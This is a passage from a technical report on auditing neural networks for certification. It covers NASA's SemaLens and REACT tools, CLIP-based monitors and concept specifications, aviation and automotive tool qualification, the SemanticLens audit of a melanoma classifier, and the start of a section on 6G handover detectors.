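The paper's example is a requirement for an experimental NASA rover: "Once the rover is navigating a designated path, it shall continue to move" and complete the segment by reaching a traffic cone. REACT first has a large language model rewrite this sentence in restricted English, whose fixed grammar allows only one reading of each sentence. Because the original may have several readings, the model usually produces several candidate rewrites.

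REACT then looks for scenarios that some candidates allow and others don't, and shows them to an engineer. For example, the rover might reach a cone, continue along the path and stop short of a second cone. This is acceptable if the requirement means "reach a cone once", but not if it means "reach a cone whenever you are on a path". The engineer accepts or rejects each scenario until one candidate is left.

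Next, REACT translates that candidate into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A simple version of the rover requirement would be

G(on_path → F cone_encounter)

Here G means "at every step" and F means "at this step or a later one". The formula requires that whenever the rover is on the path, it encounters a cone then or later. REACT also compares the formulas for different requirements to find conflicts, and generates test cases, each linked to its requirement.

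*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) provides some evidence that the translation into logic works. It extends FRET, the NASA tool that REACT would use for this step, to requirements that involve probabilities. The researchers expressed all 21 requirements that an industrial partner had supplied for an aircraft perception system. But they apparently wrote the structured sentences themselves, so the study does not show how well a language model would write them.

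REACT traces requirements to tests. Developers can already do this for a neural network, so REACT may make the work faster and the requirements clearer, but it does not supply the missing intermediate links between requirements and tests, which would have to come from SemaLens.

### The rover monitor

To check the rover requirement, a program converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as it reads a sequence of images. The automaton for the formula above needs only two states. It switches to "waiting" when an image shows the rover on the path without a cone, and to "satisfied" when an image shows a cone. In the paper's example, the monitor returns true from the third image onward.

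The monitor uses CLIP to calculate the similarity between each image and captions that describe "on path" or "cone encounter", and counts the predicate as true if the score is above 0.4. Mavridou and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.4. The score measures how well a caption fits an image, not distance, so a cone that is clearly visible from ten metres away might pass the threshold before the rover has reached it.

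Another problem is that the requirement has no deadline. The monitor stays in the "waiting" state whether the rover is stuck or still driving, because either way it might reach the cone later. The engineers would need to add a deadline before the monitor could report a failure during the drive. REACT's scenarios are supposed to reveal gaps like this.

### Looking at inputs and looking inside the network

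Only some of SemaLens concerns what a network has learned.

| Function | What it examines | What engineers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A sequence of camera images | Whether events follow the requirement |
| Image generation | New test images that another AI model creates from text | Whether the network copes with unusual scenes |
| Black-box coverage | A set of unlabelled images | Which features have too few images |
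| White-box coverage | The network's activations for those images | Which features the network appears to represent |
| Analysis and debugging | The network's activations for right and wrong answers | Which concepts go with each kind of answer |

The monitor would work the same way if the rover had no neural network. Black-box coverage resembles an automatic version of the domain coverage model that Aravantinos and Diehl proposed. CLIP compares every image with a phrase such as "a street in fog", and the engineers count the images that score above a threshold. This could save a lot of labelling, but people still have to decide which features to count.

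White-box coverage and debugging could support a concept audit. Both need a way to translate a network's activations into CLIP's space, where engineers can compare them with words. (Other researchers use CLIP to label single neurons, including those in a melanoma classifier.)

### A language for concept specifications

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues built such a translation and a language for writing specifications with it. They tested both on ResNet18, an image classifier, using about 26,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. People had labelled the photographs with 18 attributes, such as "metallic", "wheels" and "hairy".

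They split the classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of 512 numbers, and a head, which turns that list into scores for the ten classes. CLIP also represents each image as 512 numbers, but they mean different things. To translate from one list to the other, the team used a simple formula:

r(z) = Mz + d

Here z is the classifier's list, M is a 512 × 512 table of numbers, and d is another list of 512 numbers. The team fitted M and d so that r(z) was as close as possible, on average, to CLIP's embedding of the same image. To find the direction for "metallic" in CLIP's space, the team averaged the embeddings of many captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", so they didn't have to collect example images of metal.

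The basic statement in the language is that one concept is stronger than another. For instance, this specification requires that if the classifier's answer is "truck", its activations must be closer to "metallic" than to "hairy":

predict(truck) ⇒ metallic > hairy

Engineers can combine such statements with "and", "or" and "not". The comparison needs no fixed threshold like the rover monitor's 0.4. No formula over pixels can define "metallic", so CLIP supplies the meaning instead.

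The team used the attribute labels to write the specifications. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the photographs of that class had it, and they required each relevant attribute to be stronger than each irrelevant one. Trucks have six relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons. All ten classes together have 522 comparisons.

On test photographs of trucks, most of the comparisons held nearly all the time, except those involving "text". These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the comparisons describe typical trucks. A map that recovered only the class from the activations, and then returned CLIP's average embedding for a truck, would probably satisfy most of them. To show that the network represents "metallic" separately from "truck", an auditor would need images in which the two don't occur together, such as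 wooden carts and metal statues of dogs.

### What the proofs cover

Mangal and colleagues also tried to prove the specifications for whole regions of possible activations. "Metallic is stronger than hairy" means

cos(r(z), q₁) > cos(r(z), q₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the directions for "metallic" and "hairy". Both sides divide by the length of r(z), so it cancels out:

r(z) · q₁/‖q₁‖ > r(z) · q₂/‖q₂‖

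This is a linear inequality in z. The head of this classifier is a single linear layer, so "truck scores higher than every other class" is also a set of linear inequalities. A solver can search for a z that the head classifies as a truck but is closer to "hairy". If none exists, the specification holds throughout the region. Each search took at most a few seconds because the solver does not have to analyse the encoder, which contains nearly all of the network.

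The region is difficult to choose. For each of the 512 activations, the team set the bounds at the lowest and highest values among photographs that the network had classified as trucks. The resulting region includes many combinations of values that no photograph would produce, just as a region covering the full range of human heights and weights would include a newborn's height with a heavy adult's weight.

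As a result, the specifications held only in small regions. The team used patterns of neuron activations to divide the trucks into 11 smaller regions and the cars into 10, which made the violations smaller. Three of these 21 regions had no violations, but each contained only a single point. When the team checked CLIP itself the same way, the solver found a counterexample to every specification. Mangal and colleagues think that many violations come from unrealistic combinations of activations, so a failed proof does not show that the network has a fault.

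A successful proof applies to the real network for any image whose activations fall inside the region. But it is a proof about r(z), which is only an approximation of what CLIP would say about the image. The two are the same only if the alignment is "faithful", which means that

r(f(x)) = g(x) for every image x,

where f is the classifier's encoder and g is CLIP's. Without this, the proof still constrains the activations, but the word "metallic" may no longer mean what it means in CLIP.

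The alignment was not fully faithful here. On test images, the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. In one case, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP classified the photograph as a plane, but classified the classifier's translated activations as a ship. Even faithful alignment would not be enough, because CLIP's representation of "metallic" must also match what the requirement's writers meant by the word. Mangal and colleagues deal with both problems by testing the readings on photographs, so the proof is only as reliable as those tests.

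The specifications also don't cover how a component affects the decision. They can show that "metallic" accompanies the answer "truck", but not that the classifier relies on it.

### Using the map to find faults

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) later studied the same classifier in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* and used disagreements like the one about the plane to locate faults. They blame the encoder if CLIP recognises the photograph but gets the translated activations wrong, and the head if CLIP gets both right but the classifier still answers wrongly.

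The classifier got 163 of 5,000 test images wrong. CLIP recognised 145 of these, and the method attributed 61 of those errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check the method, the team randomised some of the network's weights. When they randomised weights throughout the encoder, the method correctly attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder, and when they randomised weights in the head, it correctly attributed 98% to the head. But when they randomised only one block of layers within the encoder, the method attributed just 28% of the errors to the encoder.

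This approach can mislead an auditor because it treats a poor translation as the network's mistake, although the map could also be at fault. Hu and colleagues conclude that the classifier is poor at identifying text on trucks. In the earlier study, however, comparisons involving "text" also performed poorly when CLIP processed the photographs directly, so the weakness may be in CLIP and the classifier may recognise text well. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the classifier has trouble with wheels, but they base this on eight misclassified trucks.

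Hu and colleagues then tried to detect errors while the classifier was running. For each class, they recorded which comparisons usually held for correct answers and which held for incorrect ones, then checked which pattern a new image resembled more. Overall, this caught 16.3% of the misclassified images and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the others. At those rates, the method would catch about 27 of the 163 errors in the full test set and raise about 240 false alarms. The detection rates for individual classes look much better, at 50% to 100%, but the evaluation had only about 40 misclassified images across all ten classes.

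The method did better on images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. It caught between 63% and 74% of them for most kinds of attack. It caught only 10% for one kind, but the classifier resisted that attack well.

### How reliable the interpreting model is

CLIP classified 98.8% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 96.7% for the network it was used to check. But Hu and colleagues found that its robust accuracy, which measures how well its answers hold up when an image is changed, was only 14.8% for changes in brightness. This weakness would make CLIP a poor choice for checking the network in a car that drives at dusk.

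Requirements also use negation, which these models handle badly. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models on 79,000 examples, with tasks such as finding images that contain one object but not another. The models often did no better than chance. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, put 7,379 two-choice questions to 20 models and found that the models were much less accurate when questions were negated. As model size increased, accuracy first fell and then rose.

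An auditor who gives CLIP the caption "a street with no pedestrians" may therefore get a high score for an image of a street full of pedestrians. Engineers can avoid this in the specification language by asking CLIP about "pedestrians" and putting the "not" in the logic. The rover's automaton does the same with "cone encounter". Mangal and colleagues suggest that engineers could later put combinations such as "wheels and metallic" into the caption, but the results on negation are a good reason to keep at least "not" out of it.

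Spatial relations are harder to move into the logic because a person or a system has to judge how far away a car is. In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues asked eight models which vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians were to the left, to the right or ahead, and how far away they were. The table gives F1 scores. The last column is for LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images, after the team trained it further on driving scenes.

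| How the researchers asked | Best model without extra training | LLaVA 1.5 with extra training |
|---|---|---|
| One open question about the image | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| A yes-or-no question for each type of object and position | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| An open question about each object, with its true outline marked | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Yes-or-no questions about each object, with its true outline marked | 0.61 | 0.93 |

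These scores also penalise counting errors. A model that reports two pedestrians on the right when there are three loses recall, even though it got their position correct. The study does not separate counting errors from position errors.

Toledo and colleagues then used the improved model in a monitor much like the rover's. It checked three rules about braking, such as that a car travelling at 25 mph or more must brake if something stays within 25 metres. Across 199 recorded drives, the monitor caught 27 of 34 violations and raised four false alarms. In one of the misses, the model put a car beyond 40 metres when it was slightly closer. These results are the best evidence that a monitor like the one in SemaLens could work, but this monitor needed a model other than CLIP and extra training on labelled driving scenes.

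Some newer models still need a lot of adjustment. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), two models judged whether a car's path in a driving simulator was safe. Without adjustment, Qwen flagged about 5% of the unsafe cases and Cosmos about 39%. After the researchers trained a small additional model on the models' internal representations and calibrated its warnings on cases with known answers, both figures rose to almost 90%. The researchers caution that successive frames from the same drive are not independent, which breaks an assumption of their statistical method.

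The strongest models available in late 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes. But an auditor cannot simply replace CLIP with a chatbot, because the map requires a model that places images and phrases in the same space.

### Whether such a tool could be qualified

RTCA's *Software Tool Qualification Considerations* (2011), known as DO-330, is the aviation guidance on qualifying a tool to replace human checking. Qualification levels run from 1, the most demanding, to 5, the least, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. The required level depends on what a mistake by the tool could do and how critical the aircraft software is.

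| Use of the tool | Software Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It checks something, and developers also use the result to reduce other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| It only checks something | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A concept audit checks a network without changing it. EASA currently accepts networks only at Levels C and D, so the audit would need qualification level 5. But if the audit only supplements the required evidence, it would need no qualification.

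In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) explains that a tool's user must write operational requirements for the tool, check that they are complete enough for the purpose, and test the tool in the setting where it will run. Level 5 does not require an account of how the tool works inside, so an opaque model such as CLIP could qualify in principle. Level 4 would be much harder, because the developer must describe everything the tool does, and nobody can do that for CLIP.

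Even at level 5, the user would need a requirement such as "The tool shall recognise a wheelchair in at least 99% of the images that contain one." To show this with 99% confidence, the user would have to test the tool on about 460 labelled images of wheelchairs, and it would have to recognise every one. Testing 18 concepts this way would take more than 8,000 images, and similar tests would have to cover false detections. The user would therefore have to do much of the labelling that CLIP was supposed to avoid. The user would also have to repeat the tests on the translated activations for every network, because each network needs its own map.

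The tool also has to stay the same. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that verifies conventional software, notes that a tool may need to be qualified again after every release that changes what it can do. Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP on millions of additional captions to try to improve its handling of negation, and a version improved this way would count as a new tool. Freezing the model makes its scores repeatable, but repeatable results are not necessarily valid, as *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) stresses.

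An applicant can sometimes qualify a small checking program instead of a complex tool. In a study for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) had verification tools produce a certificate for each proof, which a small, separate program could check. This should work for the solver that Mangal and colleagues used, because a solver can produce an easily checked proof that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. It does not work for CLIP, whose similarity scores come with no argument to check, so a person has to look at the image.

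A monitor that runs during flight would be part of the aircraft's software, not a tool in this sense, so CLIP would have to go through the same approval process as the network it monitors.

The car industry's rules lead to a similar result. Under ISO 26262, engineers assess whether a tool's mistake could cause a violation of a safety requirement, and how likely they are to prevent or notice the mistake. They use both assessments to assign a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, only tools at levels 2 and 3 need qualification. Siemens emphasises that the level depends on how engineers use the tool as well as on the tool itself.

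Suppose a carmaker uses CLIP to check whether its pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings. If CLIP reports a reliance that isn't there, engineers will probably notice when they look at the images or retrain the detector. If CLIP misses a real one, they may have no reason to look again. Unless separate tests would expose the problem, that puts the tool at level 3. ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify it: experience from earlier use, an assessment of its development process, direct validation, and development under a safety standard. OpenAI did not develop CLIP under a safety standard, and its wide use elsewhere is little evidence that it recognizes pedestrians and road markings reliably. The carmaker would probably have to validate it directly, using labelled images that show pedestrians and crossings together and separately.

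## A melanoma classifier audited against the dermatologists' ABCDE rule

NASA's researchers have not tested their proposal, but a team at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin has used a vision-language model to audit a melanoma classifier neuron by neuron. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) contrast neural networks with aeroplanes. An Airbus A340-600 has more than four million parts, and engineers have to understand and document what they do (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025). Nobody has similar documentation for the neurons in a network, and the team's method, SemanticLens, is an attempt to produce it automatically. The team released a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work that August.

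### From a neuron to a concept

SemanticLens starts with the images that activate a neuron most strongly. For the melanoma classifier, it used the top 20 test images for each neuron. A photograph usually contains much more than what activated the neuron, so the program crops each image to the relevant part.

A vision-language model then turns each crop into an embedding, and the program averages the results:

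ϑₖ = (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(x₂₀)) / 20

Here F is the vision-language model, the x's are the crops, and ϑₖ is the embedding that represents neuron k. Averaging reduces the influence of anything that appears in only a few crops, such as a stray hair. SemanticLens gives the vision-language model images, so unlike the method of Mangal and colleagues, it does not have to translate activations into CLIP's space.

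Next, people write a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones, and the vision-language model embeds each phrase. Every neuron gets two alignment scores:

a_valid = max over valid concepts v of [cos(ϑᵥ, ϑₖ) − cos(ϑ₀, ϑₖ)]

a_spurious = max over spurious concepts s of [cos(ϑₛ, ϑₖ) − cos(ϑ₀, ϑₖ)]

The embedding ϑ₀ comes from a caption with the concept left out, such as "an image of", and subtracting it removes the similarity that almost any caption would have. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "ragged border", 0.21 to "ruler" and 0.24 to the empty caption. If "ragged border" is its best match on the valid list and "ruler" its best match on the spurious list, its valid score is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 and its spurious score is 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03, so it counts as valid. If neither score is above zero, the neuron represents an unexpected concept.

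### Which neurons matter

A neuron that represents a ruler is harmless if it does not affect the answer. To estimate each neuron's importance, the team used Concept Relevance Propagation, which divides the network's score for an answer among the neurons that produced it. It works backwards one layer at a time. In the simplest version, neuron i receives the share

Rᵢ = R × aᵢwᵢ / (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ),

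where R is the relevance to be divided, the a's are the activations in the layer below, and the w's are the weights that connect them to the score. If three neurons contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a score of 10, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The program can also follow a single neuron's share all the way back to the pixels. This gives a heatmap for that neuron, which SemanticLens uses to crop the images.

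The team rates a neuron by its highest share on any test image. This is cautious, because a neuron that matters in only a few images still gets a high rating. But the shares describe how the network reached its score, not what the score would have been without the neuron.

### Unexpected concepts and the "ox" test

A search with concept activation vectors starts from a concept somebody has already thought of, so it cannot find unexpected ones. SemanticLens examines the neurons instead, so an auditor can trace backwards from the network to the requirements.

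Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated this on ResNet50v2, a network that classifies everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. They listed concepts for the class "ox", such as horns, ploughing and grassland. Several neurons that mattered for "ox" matched nothing on the list. The images associated with these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which tend to appear in photographs of oxen. The neuron for Indian people also influenced the classes "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw". The team added the three concepts to its list of spurious concepts.

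This is the most complete backward trace of any method so far, but an applicant could reduce the number of unexpected concepts by writing longer lists. Each neuron's score is its best match on a list, so adding a phrase can raise the score but never lower it. People write the lists and inspect the neurons that match nothing, so the description on Fraunhofer HHI's project page, *SemanticLens*, "minimal human input", is more accurate than the preprint's "without human input".

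The team used an image generator to test whether the spurious concepts could lead the network to answer "ox" when no ox was present. It then measured the AUC, the probability that a random photograph of an ox gets a higher "ox" score than a random generated picture. When the pictures showed only an Indian person, only a palm tree or only a cart, the AUC was above 0.98, so they rarely outscored the photographs. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

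The team repeated the test on a second network, VGG-16, in which the audit had found no palm-tree neuron. Palm trees affected VGG-16 much less, as expected from the audit. This is good evidence that the labels describe something real, provided the generated pictures contain no oxen. An image generator might add an ox to a picture of a cart even if the prompt didn't mention one.

Dreyer and colleagues also audited ResNet50v2 on 26 other classes, with about 15 valid concepts for each. In every class, at least one important neuron matched no valid concept. The network used snow to recognise a shovel, a child to recognise a screwdriver and a Black person to recognise a steel drum.

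The result partly reflects how the team wrote the lists. Snow counts against the network for "shovel", but the team listed "Running through snow" as a valid concept for "red fox" and "Open water view" as one for "pier". A background concept may also influence the network too little to cause many errors. The audit shows that these associations are common, but an engineer would need something like the "ox" test to find out which are dangerous.

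### The melanoma audit

The ABCDE rule is a guide to the visible signs of melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and evolution (change over time). The team used it to write the valid concepts for a VGG-16 network that sorts images into "melanoma" and "other". The images came from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 dermoscopic photographs, taken through a magnifying instrument. The team labelled the 512 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer using WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

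The audit found several of the concepts a dermatologist would hope for. Some neurons represented a blue-white veil or irregular streaks, which suggest melanoma, and others a regular border, which suggests a harmless mole. But neuron 403 represented a measuring scale, neuron 508 a blue plaster and neuron 272 red skin. All three were highly relevant to the network's decisions. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

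Correlations in the data explain why. *ICON decomposition* (2026), another concept audit on the same collection, reports a correlation of 0.22 between red colour and benign moles, and 0.18 between rulers and melanoma. These correlations are weak, but a network can evidently learn from them.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the test set contained no melanomas with a plaster or red skin. A network that treated either as a sign of a harmless lesion would have been right every time. The mistake would appear only when a patient with melanoma also had irritated skin or a plaster nearby. Similar shortcuts have affected a certified product. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surgical ink on the skin reduced the product's specificity, the share of harmless lesions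 it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

The team had made its network easier to audit by adding a training penalty that discourages strong activations, which tends to give neurons more specific roles. In a separate experiment with a related network and everyday photographs, a much stronger penalty raised the average similarity among the images that activate a neuron most from 36% to 48%. The neurons of a melanoma classifier trained without this penalty might be harder to label.

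### Pruning and retraining

The researchers tried two ways to correct the network. They first pruned the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious. Separately, they retrained the network after deleting the training images that contained rulers, plasters or red skin and pasting artificial versions of these features onto other images at random. The features then appeared with both diagnoses, so they no longer helped to predict the answer.

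Both methods slightly improved accuracy on clean test images, and accuracy on melanomas rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The more important test was to add the spurious concepts to clean images. The team pasted in rulers and plasters from real photographs, and imitated red skin by mixing pink into every pixel:

new colour = 0.7 × old colour + 0.3 × (231, 128, 151)

The three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue in the average image with red skin. Pruning barely helped, since the tint still reduced the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20 percentage points, according to the preprint. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to all three concepts. The test may somewhat overstate this improvement, because the objects added in the test probably resembled those pasted in during training.

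The direction of the drop is puzzling. If red skin counts as evidence for "other", a red tint should help the network with harmless lesions and make it miss more melanomas. Members of the same group did find this pattern in a later experiment, reported in *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025). They trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, the model that had labelled the neurons in the first audit. Adding red reduced the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The first audit's preprint may have swapped the two classes, or the tint may have affected the first network differently, since it also changes the colour of the lesion. The direction matters to patients because mistaking a harmless lesion for melanoma leads to unnecessary tests, while missing a melanoma leaves a cancer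 untreated.

In the later experiment, the researchers trained a more robust classifier by adding random amounts of the "red" direction to the embeddings. Adding red now reduced its accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the original classifier. But the main red component now counted as evidence for melanoma, which the researchers note is valid if the redness is in the lesion itself. Retraining can therefore reverse a component's role without changing its label, which is another reason to repeat the audit afterwards.

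Other work on coloured patches in the ISIC images suggests that deleting the affected training images is not enough. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that found the patches without prior information about them and produced concepts such as "orange circular marker". Inserting a patch caused its classifier to misclassify 74.9% of the malignant images it had initially recognised. After the researchers removed the training images with patches and retrained the final stage, the figure was still 59.9%. Pasting the objects onto images of both classes, as the SemanticLens team did, may work better because the network then trains on direct evidence that the objects do not matter. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) instead edits the trained network, using only ten cleaned images. This also reduced reliance on the patches and could be useful where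 retraining is too expensive.

### A neuron's label as a trace link

Even after Dreyer and colleagues deleted every neuron they had labelled as spurious, the network still responded strongly to red. The labels were probably correct, but they did not cover everything in the network that carries information about redness. Some of that information may have been in neurons with other labels, such as one that responds mainly to a pink lesion and weakly to pink skin. By contrast, deleting the function `silence_warnings` from a program stops it from silencing warnings, unless the program contains a second copy.

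Neuron labels are therefore much more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If a neuron labelled "ruler" strongly affects the answer, that is a good reason to investigate. But if an audit finds no such neuron, the network may still use rulers through a combination of neurons. A certifying authority should ask for the test with added rulers in either case.

The labels themselves vary in quality. To measure this, the team generated 40 pictures of each concept and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to them. The score for a label is

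φ = (a_label − a_min) / (a_max − a_min),

where a_label is the neuron's average activation for pictures of its assigned concept, and a_min and a_max are its lowest and highest averages for any concept on the list. A score of 1 means that no other concept activates the neuron more. The table gives average scores for a VGG-16 trained on everyday photographs, which has the same basic design as the melanoma classifier. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are two other labelling methods.

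| Concepts to choose from | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 1,344 objects, parts, colours and textures | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 531 parts and attributes of objects | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The middle row is the most worrying for a skin audit, because concepts such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil" are shapes, colours and textures rather than whole objects. SemanticLens did better on ResNet50v2, scoring 0.75 with the class names. The team could not run this test on the melanoma classifier because they had no suitable generator for skin lesion images. *LINE* (2026), which presents another labelling method, also describes the lack of suitable generators as an obstacle in medical imaging.

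SemanticLens also labels a neuron using only the images that activate it most strongly. Twenty images are less than 1% of the 2,533 in the melanoma test set, and a neuron may respond to something else at lower activation levels. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) discusses this limitation in earlier labelling methods. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether contrasting examples lead to better labels, and includes skin lesions as a case study. Contrasting examples could help distinguish red skin from a red lesion, which the top images alone might not do.

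Checking labels is difficult too. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common measures of label quality give the same score even after massive changes to the concept labels. An applicant who reports a high score would first have to show that the measure gives bad labels a lower one.

### Testing the audit on networks with known answers

Rahman and colleagues tested an audit more directly by training classifiers to detect one known concept each, such as irregular pigmentation, and checking whether the audit could identify that concept. Their audit uses an image generator with a separate control for each of seven signs on another checklist used by dermatologists. They turn up one control, keep the others fixed, and measure how the classifier's score changes.

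This audit identified the right concept in all 16 of the main test classifiers, while concept activation vectors did so in 11. An earlier version of the test failed when the researchers tried to train a classifier on the blue-white veil, which is rare in the images. The two groups of training images differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil, so the classifier had apparently learned the wrong concept. The generator is also imprecise. Turning up pigmentation changed the measured veil more than the measured pigmentation.

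The most useful check used 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, which could not have learned anything about melanoma. Under the original rule, the audit would have identified four of them as pigmentation detectors. An auditor therefore needs to compare a melanoma classifier's response to a concept with that of classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses. By this standard, the real classifiers did rely on pigmentation, because their average response to it was about four times as strong.

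Rahman and colleagues did not test SemanticLens, but the same approach would work. A manufacturer could deliberately train a network to rely on rulers, run the audit, and see whether it detects that reliance. It could then repeat the test for each of the other concepts on its spurious list.

### Whether the ABCDE rule is a requirement

The ABCDE rule describes how people look for melanomas, and some of it makes little sense for a network that receives one photograph. A requirement for a melanoma classifier would state what it must achieve, such as finding 95% of melanomas. Fraunhofer HHI nevertheless describes the audits as checks against "human-defined requirements".

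| Letter | Phrases on the team's list | What one photograph can show |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | "asymmetric lesion", "irregular pigment network" | Both |
| Border | "ragged border", "notched border" | Both |
| Colour | "blue-white veil", "shades of brown" | Both, although the second fits many harmless moles |
| Diameter | "larger than 6mm", "large mole" | Neither, unless the scale is known |
| Evolving | "growing", "crusty surface" | The crust but not the growth |

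Diameter is particularly hard to audit. If the magnification varies, a ruler may be the only thing in the photograph that shows how large the mole is, yet the ruler is on the spurious list. Labelling a neuron "ruler" doesn't show whether the network is reading the scale correctly, which would be valid, or merely detecting that a ruler is present, which would be a shortcut.

The lists also have gaps. *CAMEO* (2026) names rulers, dark corners and the tone of the surrounding skin as misleading cues that recur in dermoscopic images. The spurious list includes the first two but not skin tone. A neuron that responds to tanned skin might even count as valid, because "shades of tan" is on the list for colour. There is evidence for this concern in an earlier audit of five skin classifiers by the University of Washington and Stanford team featured in Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024). According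 to Rahman and colleagues, the audit found that the classifiers used pigmentation in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

The list also omits printed words. *X-SYS* (2026), which describes an interactive version of SemanticLens, gives an example in which adding the word "regular" to a picture of a melanoma makes a medical model misclassify it.

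A network that detects melanoma by valid signs outside the ABCDE rule should not fail an audit for that reason. Checklists leave out information that matters. In one dataset that experts labelled with the seven signs of another checklist, 30.3% of the images had the same signs as an image with a different diagnosis. A classifier that used only those signs would give both images the same answer and get at least one of them wrong.

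However, accuracy alone does not justify accepting an unfamiliar sign. The shape of the dark corners depends on the instrument, so it can reveal which clinic took the photograph. If one clinic sees mostly serious cases, a network could use the corners to improve its test results, and then fail at a new clinic. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) offers a practical test: a spurious concept is not a physical attribute of the object itself. This test rules out dark corners but not an unfamiliar texture inside the lesion. Redness around the lesion is harder to classify, since it may be a real symptom.

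The three kinds of finding therefore call for different responses. If an ABCDE concept is missing, the manufacturer should check whether the network misses melanomas that show it, but the absence is not a defect in itself. If a spurious concept has a strong influence, the network should fail the audit. If a concept is unexpected, dermatologists should examine the images, and engineers should test whether the sign still predicts melanoma at clinics that supplied no training data.

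The spurious list is also easier to turn into requirements than the ABCDE rule. For example, a manufacturer could require that adding a ruler outside the lesion not change the melanoma score by more than two percentage points. Engineers could test this without looking inside the network. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar test for surgical ink. The test adds four purple dots to artificial skin images and measures the change in the model's estimate of malignancy, separately for light and dark skin.

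There is still an argument for the ABCDE rule when a doctor makes the final decision, because the doctor can check "ragged border" against the photograph but has no way to judge a texture that dermatologists have never described. A manufacturer could therefore require the device to explain its answers in ABCDE terms wherever they apply, and to alert the doctor when they do not.

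## A radio-network controller and large language models: testing whether a concept is used

The melanoma audit needed a vision-language model to recognise a ragged border because nobody can write a formula for one. Mobile-phone networks are an easier case because a written standard already gives formulas for many of the concepts that govern them. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (Jiang, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes using those formulas to audit AI functions that make decisions such as which cell a phone should connect to. It also tests whether the decisions depend on the concepts it finds, which the rules for TaxiNet and the pedestrian detectors did not establish.

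### A concept with an exact definition

A cell is the area that one antenna serves. As a phone moves, the network has to hand it over from one cell to the next. The rules come from 3GPP, an international partnership of telecommunications standards bodies. Under one of them, the A3 event, the network considers a handover only when a neighbouring cell's signal is stronger than the current cell's by a set margin:

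Mₙ + Oₙ > Mₛ + Oₛ + H + E

Mₙ and Mₛ are the measured signals of the neighbouring and current (or "serving") cells, and Oₙ and Oₛ are corrections for each cell and its frequency. H and E make up the margin, which stops a brief fluctuation from triggering an unnecessary handover. If the current cell measures −100 dBm, the corrections are zero, H is 1 dB and E is 3 dB, the neighbour's signal must exceed −96 dBm. A neighbour at −95 dBm meets the condition, but one at −97 dBm does not.

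A short program can therefore check whether A3 holds in any scenario. Jiang and colleagues call such a program a detector. They propose a library of detectors, each based on a clause of the standard, for operators and regulators to approve. Everyone who runs the A3 detector on the same measurements gets the same answer, whereas in the earlier audits two dermatologists could disagree about a border and CLIP could misjudge it.

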